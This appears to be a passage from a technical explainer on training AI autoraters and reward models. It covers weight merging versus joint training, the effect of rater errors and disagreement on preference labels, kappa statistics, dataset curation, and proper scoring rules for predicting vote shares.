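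Zangooei and colleagues also gave the same test to three much larger models with instructions but no training. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 78.6, GPT 5.6 scored 76.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 71.8, all well below the 90.4 of the small, jointly trained model. Most of this lead doesn't come from training on pairs, because training on single answers alone had already reached 87.9. The large models did very badly at spotting AI-written text, and two of the three scored below the 50 or so that random guessing would give. Without that criterion, the average is 93.6 for the small model and 84.1 for GPT 5.6, the best of the three. GPT 5.6 and Gemini 3.6 Flash did slightly better than the small model at checking whether a software tool had received the right inputs. None of the three is among the strongest models of late 2026, and none saw labelled examples that would show the cutoff each dataset uses.

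### Why did merging work better in Prometheus 2?

An earlier and widely copied experiment reached a different conclusion about joint training. Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024), in *Prometheus 2*, trained one copy of a model to give scores from 1 to 5 and another copy to choose between two answers. They then merged the copies by averaging their weights. In the simplest version, each weight of the merged model is

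θ_merged = α × θ_score + (1 − α) × θ_pair

where α is a number between 0 and 1. (The released models use a variant that first drops some of the changes made in training and enlarges the others to compensate.) For the scoring tests, the table gives the correlation with GPT-4's scores. For the pairwise tests, it gives the agreement with human choices.

| Training | Scoring, 7B model | Pairwise, 7B model | Scoring, 8x7B model | Pairwise, 8x7B model |
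|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.417 | 64.1% | 0.541 | 74.6% |
| Scores only | 0.539 | 64.8% | 0.625 | 64.4% |
| Pairs only | – | 72.6% | – | 75.4% |
| Both together | 0.485 | 73.1% | 0.595 | 75.3% |
| Merger | 0.624 | 73.5% | 0.670 | 79.2% |

Merging beat joint training on all four measures. Training on scores alone made the larger model ten points worse at pairwise judging, so skill in one format does not reliably carry over to the other.

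Zangooei and colleagues try to explain the conflicting results through the curvature of the two losses. Near its lowest point, a loss is shaped roughly like a bowl. Along a single weight θ,

loss ≈ lowest loss + ½ × H × (θ − θ*)²

where θ* is the best value of the weight and H is the curvature, which measures how steeply the loss rises on either side. If the two losses count equally, joint training ends at

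θ_joint = (H_score × θ*_score + H_pair × θ*_pair) / (H_score + H_pair)

Merging with α at one half gives the plain average of the two best values, whatever the curvatures are.

Suppose the best value of a weight is 0 for scoring and 1 for comparing, and the scoring loss has a curvature of 10 while the pairwise loss has a curvature of 0.1. Joint training puts the weight at 0.1/10.1, or about 0.01, where the scoring loss is almost at its minimum. Merging puts it at 0.5, which adds ½ × 10 × 0.5², or 1.25, to the scoring loss and barely lowers the pairwise loss. If the curvatures are equal, both methods give 0.5. Minimal pairs such as the two egg answers should give the pairwise loss high curvature for weights that affect the criterion and low curvature for weights that affect style, and joint training can use that difference.

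So far this gives merging no advantage, but Zangooei and colleagues point out that it can reduce sampling error. A model trained on limited data ends up some distance from its ideal weights. Averaging the weights of two models halves the variance of this error if their errors are independent, which requires separate training data. In their experiment, the pairs came from the same items as the single answers, so the errors were correlated and averaging removed little of them. They argue that merging worked in Prometheus 2 because its scores and comparisons came from separate datasets.

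That explanation doesn't fit how Kim and colleagues built their data. They took 20,000 instructions, each with five answers that GPT-4 had written to match scores from 1 to 5. They then paired the answers and labelled the higher-scoring one in each pair the winner. Only the written feedback on each pair was new, so the scores and comparisons shared the same instructions, answers and source of labels.

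Zangooei and colleagues also calculate that joint training on all the data reduces the variance as much as an equal merger does. Sampling error can therefore explain why a merged model beats one trained on scores alone, but not why it beats one trained on both formats together.

Kim and colleagues tested whether averaging alone could explain the gain by merging two models trained on the same format with different random seeds. The merged model was slightly worse at both scoring and pairwise judging, which suggests that the gain came from combining formats. The test isn't conclusive, because two models trained on the same data share many errors.

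One remaining difference is that the paired answers in Prometheus 2 varied in many ways at once, so the pairwise loss may have been steep for weights that matter little to scoring. Joint training would then have moved those weights too far towards the pairwise task. Nobody has measured the curvatures in either experiment, and Kim and colleagues say that the success of merging remains hard to explain. A developer with both kinds of data can try both methods with little extra compute, since merging requires no training beyond that of the two separate models.

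### Which format suits which purpose?

For pass/fail decisions, an autorater should train on scores or yes/no labels and judge one answer at a time. Wang and colleagues recommend regression models for removing bad examples from training data, because a developer can set a threshold such as "at least 3 out of 4". Their best Bradley-Terry model gave rewards between −33.5 and 2.7 on RewardBench, and a reward of −5 can be interpreted only by comparing it with the rewards of other answers to the same prompt. Minimal pairs, if available, are worth adding to the training data, but they should not replace labelled single answers.

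For reinforcement learning, Wang and colleagues favour Bradley-Terry models, ideally initialised from a regression model. Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero point, but this does little harm because reinforcement learning mostly depends on which of several answers to one prompt is better. A reward model also needs only about as much computation as generating one token, while a judge that writes a comparison may generate hundreds of tokens.

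A reward model trained on comparisons is a sensible default for measuring which of two chatbots people prefer. It has no position bias, its verdicts cannot form cycles, and on the matched data it was more accurate than models given both answers together. A direct comparison makes more sense when a person reviewing the verdict needs to see the reasons, or when a difference is visible only with the answers side by side. The judge should then be given each pair in both orders. If the comparison covers many chatbots, each should be compared with several others.

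The developer of a generative autorater should choose the evaluation format before training. Kim and colleagues warn that an open model trained to give scores from 1 to 5 and choose between two answers loses the flexibility to do other kinds of evaluation, such as ranking five answers or filling in a checklist.

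## How do errors in the ratings limit the autorater?

A rater who misreads an answer, guesses or clicks the wrong button can record the wrong winner. That mistake counts against an autorater that picked the better answer if it is in the test set, and trains the autorater to prefer the worse answer if it is in the training set. The effect on test scores is easy to calculate, but the effect on training depends on whether different raters make the same mistakes.

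### What does agreement with human raters measure?

Suppose that every pair has a better answer and that each rater misses it at rate *e*, independently of the other raters. (People also disagree because they want different things, which is a separate problem.) An autorater that is right at rate *a* matches a rater's verdict when both are right or both are wrong:

measured agreement = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

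If raters err independently on 20% of pairs, two of them agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of pairs. A perfect autorater agrees with each rater on only 80%.

| Raters' error rate | Two raters agree | A perfect autorater agrees with a rater |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82% | 90% |
| 20% | 68% | 80% |
| 30% | 58% | 70% |
| 40% | 52% | 60% |

An autorater that matches raters as often as they match one another is as accurate as one rater, and it can still improve. On news summaries, Stiennon and colleagues' reward model agreed with labelers on about 67% of pairs, about as often as the labelers agreed with one another. If the labelers' errors were independent, each labeler erred on about 21% of pairs, and a perfect model would have agreed with a labeler on about 79%.

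MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, provides similar figures for chatbots. Zheng and colleagues had 58 people, mostly graduate students, compare answers from six models. On the first part of each question, two people agreed 81% of the time when neither chose a tie, and GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time. The formula implies that people erred on about 11% of pairs and GPT-4 on about 6%.

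That estimate is too favorable to GPT-4. Zheng and colleagues recorded a tie whenever GPT-4 changed its verdict with the order of the answers, so the 85% leaves out many of the pairs that were hardest for it. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time, and people agreed with one another 63% of the time. Random verdicts would agree 33% of the time. GPT-4 may also make some of the same mistakes as people, which would raise agreement without raising accuracy.

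Agreement also depends on how much the models that wrote the answers differ in quality. GPT-4 agreed with people about 70% of the time when the models were evenly matched and nearly 100% of the time when they were far apart. A developer who compares two versions of the same chatbot should expect agreement near 70%.

Rater errors do less harm when the aim is only to find the better of two autoraters. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) proves that independent errors at a constant rate e leave the expected ranking of models unchanged. These errors shrink every accuracy gap between models by a factor of 1 − 2e. With 20% errors, autoraters that are right 90% and 80% of the time would be expected to agree with 74% and 68% of the ratings, so it takes more test items to tell them apart.

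The ranking of autoraters can change if raters err more on some pairs than on others. Suppose raters are always right on half the pairs, the easy ones, and err on 40% of the other half. An autorater that is wrong on 10% of all pairs, all of them easy, agrees with the raters 70% of the time. Another that is wrong on 15% of all pairs, all of them hard, agrees with them 77% of the time. The less accurate autorater scores higher because raters often make the same mistakes.

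### Why random errors average out

Independent errors in the training data slow learning down but do not change what a model eventually learns. Diochnos presents a theorem of 1988 by Dana Angluin and Philip Laird that puts a number on the delay. Suppose that a developer has a list of *H* candidate models, one of which is always right, and picks the one that disagrees with the fewest labels. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen model's true error rate is below ε if the number of labels *m* satisfies

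m ≥ 2 ln(2H/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2e)²)

The last factor arises because label errors shrink the gaps between candidates' disagreement rates. A candidate with a true error rate of ε disagrees with the noisy labels only ε(1 − 2e) more often than the perfect candidate does. The random variation in a disagreement rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, so detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many labels.

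For a million candidates, with ε and δ both at 0.05, the formula gives about 14,000 labels if raters make no errors, 39,000 if they err 20% of the time, and 350,000 if they err 40% of the time. These numbers are sufficient, but fewer labels may be enough. The formula assumes a finite list of candidates, which doesn't fit neural networks, but Diochnos notes that the factor of 1/(1 − 2e)² remains when the set of candidates is infinite.

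Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) found the same dependence for chat models that learn directly from preference comparisons. In *Provably Robust DPO*, they showed that randomly flipping a fraction e of the comparisons multiplies the bound on a model's error by 1/(1 − 2e). The bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons, so compensating for the flips again takes 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many comparisons.

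They also derived a loss that corrects for flips, and it applies to reward models too:

corrected loss = [(1 − e) × loss for the recorded choice − e × loss for the opposite choice] / (1 − 2e)

In the earlier JavaScript pair, the reward model scored the better response 0.8 points higher. The ordinary loss is 0.37 for the correct label and 1.17 for the flipped one. With e at 0.2, the corrected loss is 0.10 if the rater recorded the right winner and 1.44 if not. Weighting these by 0.8 and 0.2 gives 0.37, the ordinary loss for the correct label, so on average training proceeds as if the raters had made no mistakes.

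Without a correction for flipped labels, an autorater trained on many labels, 20% of them randomly flipped, would learn to give even the most obvious winner only an 80% chance of being preferred, which is a reward difference of 1.39 in a Bradley-Terry model. This mostly harms the autorater's stated probabilities, since the better answer still scores higher. The correction requires an estimate of the flip rate, which Chowdhury and colleagues propose finding by trying several values on held-out data.

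The formula for labels also helps in deciding whether to discard the work of raters who guess. Suppose some raters guess at random and the rest are always right. If the careful raters supply a share *s* of the labels, discarding the guessers' labels multiplies the cost by 1/s, while keeping them and averaging out the errors multiplies it by 1/s². *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) paid 41 crowd workers to decide whether "they" was singular or plural, and had to discard the work of 23. This raised the price of 100 usable labels from $40.98 to $93.33, a factor of 2.3. If those 23 had been guessing, keeping their labels would have multiplied the number needed by 5.2.

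Repeated votes on the same pair are less clearly worthwhile for training. If three raters each err 20% of the time, their majority vote is wrong 10.4% of the time. By the formula, a developer who collects three votes per pair would need 4.8 votes for each label that perfect raters would have supplied, compared with 2.8 if every vote went to a new pair. Repeated votes make more sense for a test set, because they raise a perfect autorater's score from 80% to almost 90% and show how often raters disagree.

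### Errors that raters share

Averaging ratings cancels errors only if raters err in different ways. Suppose that when the longer of two answers is worse, 60% of raters still choose it because it looks more thorough. Most labels for such pairs are then wrong, and collecting more of them reinforces the error in the autorater. Majority voting makes the labels worse, since the majority of three such raters is wrong 65% of the time. The same would happen if most raters favored answers that sound confident, even when they are worse.

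A test that uses the same raters will not reveal the problem. On these pairs, an autorater that always prefers the longer answer agrees with the raters 60% of the time, compared with 40% for one that is always right.

A better training method cannot tell from the labels alone that raters were wrong to prefer long answers, because raters with good reasons for that preference could have produced exactly the same data. Diochnos uses this kind of argument to prove a theorem about an adversary who can replace a share of the training examples. The adversary chooses replacements that make two different truths produce identical data, so no method can tell which is correct. To guarantee an error rate below 5% in every case, the adversary's share must be below 4.8%. Raters are not adversaries, but this limit is far stricter than the one for random errors, which a learner with enough data can overcome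 even at rates of 20% or 40%.

Finding an error that the autorater shares with its raters requires a test whose correct answers don't depend on the raters' taste. RM-Bench is such a test, and it varies the style of both right and wrong answers. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) reports that INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, a strong open reward model, chose the right answer on RM-Bench 92.1% of the time when style favoured that answer and 54.0% when style favoured the wrong one. The model had learned to reward style, but the test cannot show whether this came from human raters, model-written labels or the language model it was built on.

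One possible remedy is to have raters score length separately from quality. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) did this in *HelpSteer2*, and the correlation between verbosity and helpfulness in their data was only 0.06, compared with 0.26 in the older HelpSteer. They argue that a model can more easily distinguish verbosity from quality if it also learns to predict verbosity. The later experiments for HelpSteer2-Preference give this idea little support, since a model that learned all five attributes scored 92.4% on RewardBench and one that learned only helpfulness scored 93.0%.

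### What does a kappa of 0.878 mean?

Papers on preference data often report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On MT-Bench, the 81% agreement between people without ties gives a kappa of 0.62, and the 63% with ties gives about 0.45.

If the two possible verdicts are equally common and raters make independent errors at rate e, the kappa between two raters is (1 − 2e)². Errors then multiply the number of labels needed by 1/kappa, so raters with a kappa of 0.5 would have to supply about twice as many labels as perfect raters.

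For graded preferences, researchers use a weighted kappa, in which a disagreement counts in proportion to the square of its size:

weighted κ = 1 − (average squared difference between two raters' votes) / (average squared difference expected by chance)

A vote of −3 against a vote of 3 therefore counts nine times as much as −1 against 1.

In HelpSteer2-Preference, the raw votes had a weighted kappa of 0.489. Wang and colleagues then applied the filters they later used for HelpSteer3-Preference. They kept the three closest votes for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs on which even those were too far apart, which raised kappa to 0.843. Removing the 22% of pairs whose average vote rounded to zero then raised it to 0.878.

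Much of this rise follows from the procedure itself. If five raters chose between two answers by tossing a coin, at least three votes would always match. Keeping the three closest votes would then give perfect agreement and a kappa of 1, although the votes contain no information. The effect is weaker in HelpSteer2-Preference, which has six possible scores and often fewer than five votes, but it still inflates agreement. The raw 0.489 is therefore a better guide to how far two raters agree than the 0.878, which measures how similar the remaining votes are.

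HelpSteer2's scores for single answers went through a similar process. Kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after the researchers clarified the guidelines, the vendor removed raters who often disagreed with the rest, and only the three closest scores remained. Dropping answers with widely spread scores raised it to 0.791. Clearer guidelines probably made the raters more accurate, but no figure separates that gain from the effect of removing raters, scores and answers. The vendor and the researchers excluded about half of the annotations.

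Filtering can still help training. If raters err on 40% of close pairs, a label for such a pair is worth only 1/25 as much as an error-free one, so removing it loses little information about which answer is better. However, the reward model then never learns from those pairs that two answers can be almost equally good. If a developer filters the test set the same way, the measured accuracy applies only to pairs on which people agreed fairly easily. An autorater that compares two versions of one chatbot will have to judge many pairs like the ones the filter removed.

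### Do better ratings beat more ratings?

Wang and colleagues trained the same base model, Llama 3 70B, on HelpSteer2 and on three older datasets of human ratings. HelpSteer2 has only about 10,000 pairs, roughly a tenth as many as typical preference datasets. The table shows accuracy in percent on RewardBench's easy and difficult chat questions, and on "Prior Sets", an optional part made up of test pairs from earlier preference datasets:

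| Training data | Chat | Chat-Hard | Prior Sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 94.4 | 54.6 | 68.8 |
| Open Assistant | 91.3 | 59.2 | 66.7 |
| HelpSteer | 93.3 | 59.7 | 67.7 |
| HelpSteer2 | 91.3 | 80.3 | 66.5 |

On Chat-Hard, the models trained on older data scored little better than chance, and those trained on HelpSteer2 scored more than 20 points higher. At least three people rated each answer in HelpSteer2, compared with one in HelpSteer, and each rater judged both answers to a prompt in succession. But HelpSteer2's answers also came from stronger and more varied models, so cleaner ratings may explain only part of the gain.

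The other two columns show no such gain. All four models did well on the easy pairs, which need little precision. On Prior Sets, all four scored between 66% and 69%, as one would expect if errors in the test labels hide the differences between models. The raters behind those older sets may also have had different preferences from HelpSteer2's raters.

Wang and colleagues stopped using RewardBench for HelpSteer3-Preference, partly because the best models already scored above 95% and partly because some of its labels don't reliably indicate quality. In the mathematics part, for instance, right and wrong solutions format their final answers differently, so a model can pick the right one without checking the mathematics. GPT-4 chose the winner for some Chat-Hard pairs, which favours models trained on GPT-4's judgements. HelpSteer2's labels came from people, so this bias does not explain its lead.

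Changing how often each dataset appears in training can also get more from existing ratings. To build FLAMe-Opt-RM, a variant of FLAMe, Vu and colleagues took a partly trained autorater and trained it briefly on one task at a time. They measured how each task affected results in each category of RewardBench, then gave the most helpful tasks the largest weights in the training mixture. A new model trained on this mixture reached 87.0% on RewardBench after about 40,000 examples, while the original FLAMe reached 86.0% after 960,000.

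The comparison leaves out the compute needed to find the mixture. The trial runs, with up to 3,000 training steps for each of 102 tasks, could take ten times as many steps as FLAMe's whole training. Vu and colleagues point out, however, that these runs could use a smaller model and are needed only once per application.

FLAMe-Opt-RM's training mixture was tuned on RewardBench because RewardBench has no separate development set, so the model's 87.0% is not a fair held-out score. On the other eleven benchmarks, FLAMe-Opt-RM beat FLAMe on three, did worse on seven and tied on one. Its score on the original HelpSteer fell from 48.4% to 35.9%. The experiment shows that a developer can fit a mixture to a particular test with few examples, but it is weak evidence that the new mixture makes a better autorater in general.

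### Curating millions of pairs

Because careful human rating is too expensive for tens of millions of pairs, Liu and colleagues used a small number of human judgements to guide language models in rating 40 million pairs from public datasets. Over 99% of these pairs contain text written by models.

In the first stage, people checked a sample of pairs, and language models labelled others. The researchers trained a reward model on the model-labelled pairs and tested it on the human-labelled ones. For each pair that the reward model judged wrongly or with low confidence, they looked for up to eight similar pairs in the unchecked pool. Language models labelled those pairs, with similar human-labelled examples in the prompt. Eight rounds of this produced about a million pairs.

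The second stage used no further human work. The researchers trained another reward model on the human-labelled pairs alone. They used this model, the reward model from the first stage and the language models to decide which of the remaining labels to trust, which left 26 million pairs.

In an early version of the project, a model trained with 12 million additional unchecked pairs did no better than the model trained on the small starting set, while adding curated pairs kept improving performance. After training on about 290,000 curated pairs, or 1.8% of that version's data, a model with 8 billion parameters outperformed the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion.

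When Liu and colleagues reversed the labels of the 14 million pairs they had discarded and added those pairs to the training data, the average score over seven benchmarks rose from 85.8% to 88.6%. This fits the formula for errors, because if most labels in a set are wrong, reversing them all makes most of them right.

The finished model, trained without the reversed pairs, also agreed with 77.3% of the human votes in PPE. Earlier open reward models had agreed with between 59% and 64%, so they were well below the limit set by voters' mistakes.

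To see which part of the process mattered, the researchers repeated one round with different methods. Filtering by language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, which could be chance, and human checking raised it by 2.3. In a separate comparison, however, the benefit of human checking depended heavily on what the raters had to work with:

| What the raters had | Gain over the starting model |
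|---|---|
| The conversation and two answers | 0.4 points |
| Also a model-written description of the task and what to look for | 1.1 points |
| Also detailed rules, search engines and language models | 3.2 points |

Most of the gain from "human" curation thus came from people working with tools, including other AI models. In another check, people without language models matched the project's human-approved labels on 81% of objective pairs and 76% of subjective ones. Language models guided by similar human-labelled examples matched those labels on 93% and 84%. This comparison favours the language models, because the raters who made the approved labels had used language models too.

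### When raters use AI themselves

Liu and colleagues allowed raters to consult language models but made them responsible for the final verdict. The rules for HelpSteer3-Preference banned such models altogether, but a ban is hard to enforce. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed researchers, 100 of whom had run studies in which crowd workers write free text. Of those 100, 44 had noticed workers using language models. The paper also cites a study in which 34% of participants on Prolific, a recruitment site, admitted using language models to answer open-ended questions.

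Those figures may overstate the problem for preference ratings, since clicking on an answer takes less effort than writing a paragraph and gives workers less reason to use AI. But AI use is harder to detect in a click. The most common clues in the survey were unusually fast work and a writing style typical of AI, and only the first can show up in a vote for A or B. Asking for a written reason, as the HelpSteer3-Preference project did, gives a developer more to check.

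An AI suggestion can change the labels even when a person makes the final decision. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 people assigned themes to quotations from community discussions, some with a language model's suggestions and some without. Those who saw suggestions were no faster, but they felt more confident and often adopted them. Language models scored significantly higher when tested against these people's labels than against labels made without suggestions.

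Raters who copy the autorater's verdicts could raise its measured agreement with them without making it more accurate. If the autorater and each rater are right on 80% of pairs and their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of pairs. If each rater then copies the autorater on 30% of pairs and judges the rest as before, that agreement rises to about 78%. Agreement between two raters also rises, from 68% to about 71%, so the labels look more reliable too.

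When people's judgements on MT-Bench differed from GPT-4's, Zheng and colleagues showed them GPT-4's judgement. People called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. Some had probably noticed a mistake in their choice, and others may have deferred to a persuasive explanation. For test data, a developer can separate these two effects by recording each person's verdict before showing them any model's opinion.

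## What should the autorater learn when raters disagree?

Raters can disagree even when none of them makes a mistake. MultiPref, a dataset in which four people compared each pair of answers, includes a question about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer has 356 words and the other has 53, and the raters disagreed about which was better. An autorater can learn to pick the answer that most raters preferred, or to predict what share of raters would prefer each one.

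### Mistaken votes and differences of opinion

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, counted the pairs on which raters preferred opposite answers and at least one rater had more than a slight preference. These made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2, including records that HelpSteer2's builders had filtered out. They then read samples of these pairs to find the causes of disagreement, often more than one per pair. Length contributed to disagreement in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, and an unclear request in 20% and 22%. Errors in the answers, which some raters may have missed or thought unimportant, contributed in 14% and 24%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from differences in taste rather than mistakes by raters.

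Their method can't measure careless voting. They inferred the causes of disagreement from the texts, and their list has no category for a rater who guessed or clicked the wrong button. If such a rater voted on the necklace pair, the disagreement would look like one about length. Showing raters the same pair again some weeks later would be a better test, because they should usually repeat a vote that reflected a real preference, but often wouldn't repeat a guess.

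The right target for the autorater depends on why raters disagree. Suppose 30% of raters prefer "Three minutes" to "About ten minutes" as the answer to how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk. Those raters are wrong, and a good autorater should be almost certain that the ten-minute answer is better. But if 30% prefer the longer answer about necklaces, the autorater should predict 30%. An autorater trained on vote shares also learns the raters' mistakes, so when a question has a checkable answer, the developer should check it and label the question accordingly.

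### What a majority label leaves out

Suppose that 60% of people prefer answer B in one pair and 95% prefer it in another:

| | 60/40 split | 95/5 split |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | B | B |
| Share of votes the label leaves out | 40% | 5% |
| Chance that most of three random raters choose B | 65% | 99% |
| Bradley-Terry reward difference that matches the split | 0.41 | 2.94 |

The two labels are identical, so they give a model no basis for treating the pairs differently, and training pushes it towards certainty in both. With only three raters, the label for the first pair will also be A about a third of the time.

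Training an autorater on majority labels can reverse a comparison of two chatbots. Suppose that chatbot B gets 60% of the votes on 60% of prompts and 5% of the votes on the rest. An autorater that predicts every majority correctly gives B a win rate of 60%, but B receives only 38% of all votes (0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 5%). Majority labels are enough to pick the more popular answer to each prompt, but not to estimate how often people would choose one chatbot over another.

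### Proper scoring rules

Directly estimating the share of raters who prefer one response to another takes several votes on each pair, but a model trained with a proper scoring rule can learn these shares from one vote per pair. *From Retrieval to Typed Decisions* (2026) defines a scoring rule as proper if reporting the true probabilities gives the highest expected score.

One such rule is the Brier reward. Let *p* be the model's stated probability that a rater prefers B, and let *y* be 1 if the rater chose B and 0 if the rater chose A:

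reward = 1 − (p − y)²

Suppose that 70% of raters prefer B. A model that gives B a probability of 0.7 scores 0.91 when the rater chose B and 0.51 when the rater chose A, for an average of 0.79. A model that gives B a probability of 1 scores 1 or 0, for an average of 0.70. A probability of 0.5 always scores 0.75, which is better on this pair than the average for a probability of 1.

The true share is always the best answer. If a share *s* of raters prefer B, then

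average reward = 1 − s(1 − p)² − (1 − s)p²

= 1 − s(1 − s) − (p − s)²

Only the last term depends on *p*, and it is zero only when p = s.

Reinforcement learning that gives a reward of 1 for naming the rater's choice and 0 otherwise does not teach the model to match the split among raters. If a share *s* of raters choose B, a model that names B with probability *p* receives an average reward of *sp* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *p*). When *s* is 0.7, the average reward is 0.58 for naming B 70% of the time and 0.70 for naming it every time, so training pushes the model to name B every time. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) also notes that this reward is not a proper scoring rule and predicts that it will produce overconfident models.

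The logarithmic reward, which is log *p* if the rater chose B and log(1 − *p*) otherwise, is also proper. It penalizes confident mistakes much more severely than the Brier reward does. A model that gives B a 99% chance when the rater chose A gets −4.6, while the Brier reward never falls below 0. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss is the logarithmic reward with its sign changed. A reward model trained on every individual vote therefore learns to match the vote shares, unless a developer replaces the votes with majority labels.

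### Ten votes on each pair or one vote on ten times as many?

In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two small open models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, to write the probability that answer B is better. They compared two ways to use 50,000 votes. In the first, they collected ten votes on each of 5,000 pairs and used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to teach the model to write the share of votes for B. In the second, they collected one vote on each of 50,000 pairs and used reinforcement learning with a proper scoring rule as the reward. The pairs came from JudgeLM's collection, and the test set had 1,000 other pairs with ten votes each.

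In the table, "error" is the average squared difference between the model's probability and the share of the ten votes. Agreement is with the majority. Calibration error is the average gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. If it is right on 70% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence, for instance, the gap for those verdicts is 0.10. Each cell gives Gemma's figure first and then Qwen's:

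| Method | Error | Agreement | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, with reasoning | 0.107 / 0.157 | 78.9% / 72.4% | 0.087 / 0.169 |
| Prompted, with temperature scaling | 0.084 / 0.117 | 80.7% / 74.0% | 0.083 / 0.153 |
| SFT | 0.097 / 0.114 | 83.1% / 82.6% | 0.097 / 0.134 |
| SFT, with reasoning | 0.103 / 0.103 | 82.1% / 81.2% | 0.111 / 0.110 |
| Reinforcement learning, Brier | 0.076 / 0.089 | 87.1% / 85.8% | 0.088 / 0.102 |
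| Reinforcement learning, logarithmic | 0.093 / 0.119 | 85.5% / 82.4% | 0.114 / 0.147 |

Reinforcement learning with the Brier reward had the lowest error and the highest agreement on both models. It also reduced position bias. Qwen's verdict was the same in both response orders for 90% of pairs, compared with 64% when the researchers prompted it to reason first.

The probabilities are still rough. An average squared error of 0.076 corresponds to a typical error of about 28 percentage points. Chance variation in ten independent votes can account for at most 0.025 of that squared error. In one example, 70% of the votes favoured one of two descriptions of a sea anemone, but Qwen gave that description a probability of 0.99 after training with the Brier reward.

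Li and colleagues conclude that a budget is better spent on one vote for each of many pairs than on many votes for each of a few. But they changed the number of votes per pair and the training method together, and SFT may have been at a disadvantage because it treats the digits of a written probability as unrelated tokens. In a further experiment that partly separates the two changes, they trained Qwen by reinforcement learning on the 5,000 pairs with ten votes each. It did better than the untrained model but worse than with 50,000 single votes. More varied pairs therefore seem to help, which fits the earlier calculation that a vote on a new pair is usually worth more than another vote on an old one. The experiments do not show how SFT would do with the 50,000 single votes.

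The better results with the Brier reward may not carry over to other tasks. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) compared five proper scoring rules as rewards for predicting real events. The model trained with the Brier reward had the best Brier score, but the one trained with the logarithmic reward had the lowest calibration error.

### Does low calibration error mean good probabilities?

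Temperature scaling, which involves no fine-tuning, had a slightly lower calibration error than the best trained version of Gemma (0.083 against 0.088). It divides the difference between the logits for A and B by a constant chosen on held-out data. If the constant is 2, a difference of 3 becomes 1.5, and the probability of A falls from 95% to 82%. The preferred answer stays the same, so this corrects overconfidence without making the judge better at choosing the better answer.

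Calibration error alone is a poor way to choose between methods. A model that gives the same probability every time can't distinguish good answers from bad ones, but as *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) points out, it can have a calibration error of zero if that probability matches the overall frequency.

*Judging with Confidence* computes the measure against the majority label, so it also penalizes models that meet the paper's stated goal. Suppose 70% of voters prefer B on every pair in a set, and a model correctly gives B a probability of 0.7 each time. Because B is always the majority choice, the model is right every time with a confidence of 0.7, and the measure records a gap of 0.3 between accuracy and confidence. Squared error against the vote share is the better measure. On it, reinforcement learning beats temperature scaling by a little on Gemma and by more on Qwen, while temperature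 scaling beats SFT on Gemma.

### From simulated voters to people

The most serious limit is that no human cast these votes. Li and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash vote while playing one of seven personas, such as a safety advocate or a champion of concise writing. They drew the "everyday user" four times as often as any other persona, so it supplied about 40% of the votes. Different weights would have changed the "true" shares. It is also unclear whether such votes split the way people's votes do. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) cites work by Ni and colleagues, which found that language models generally struggle to predict human disagreement.

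Two tests in *Judging with Confidence* use human judgements. On PandaLM's test set, where three people judged each pair, Gemma trained with the Brier reward agreed with the majority 73.17% of the time. This is well above GPT-4's older result on the same set and slightly below the largest JudgeLM's. Gemma's F1 score, which weights wins for A, wins for B and ties equally, was barely higher than GPT-4's (0.622 against 0.618). The comparison leaves out untrained Gemma, so it does not show how much the training helped. It also tests only whether the autorater finds the majority's choice, not whether its probabilities match the share of people who chose each option.

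The second test is closer to that aim. People preferred the older Gemma 1.0 to Gemma 1.1 in 43.4% of 900 Chatbot Arena comparisons. The closest estimate from a trained autorater was 36.6%, about seven points too low.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, trained Bradley-Terry models on datasets with several human votes per pair, using either vote shares or majority labels. They tested the models on the human votes in PPE. The table shows some of their results, with the figure for vote shares first in each cell. The Brier error is the average of (p − y)², so lower is better:

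| Training data and model size | Agreement with votes | Brier error |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, 1 billion parameters | 55.6% / 56.2% | 0.248 / 0.288 |
| MultiPref, 8 billion | 60.4% / 59.9% | 0.234 / 0.275 |
| HelpSteer2, 1 billion | 57.3% / 57.4% | 0.241 / 0.241 |
| HelpSteer2, 8 billion | 60.4% / 60.0% | 0.248 / 0.235 |
| HelpSteer3, 1 billion | 59.0% / 59.0% | 0.276 / 0.291 |
| HelpSteer3, 3 billion | 60.9% / 60.3% | 0.267 / 0.285 |

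Training on vote shares made almost no difference to which answer the models preferred, but it usually improved their probabilities, most clearly on MultiPref. The probabilities were poor to begin with, and several of these models had a higher Brier error than the 0.25 they would get by answering 0.5 every time. Fang and colleagues also discarded pairs with an exact 50/50 split, so the models did not train on the most direct examples of evenly divided opinion.

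*Reducing Supervision Uncertainty Induces Model Miscalibration* reports a similar result for ratings on a scale. Models that learned the whole distribution of scores were better calibrated than models that learned an average or a yes/no label, with no loss of accuracy.

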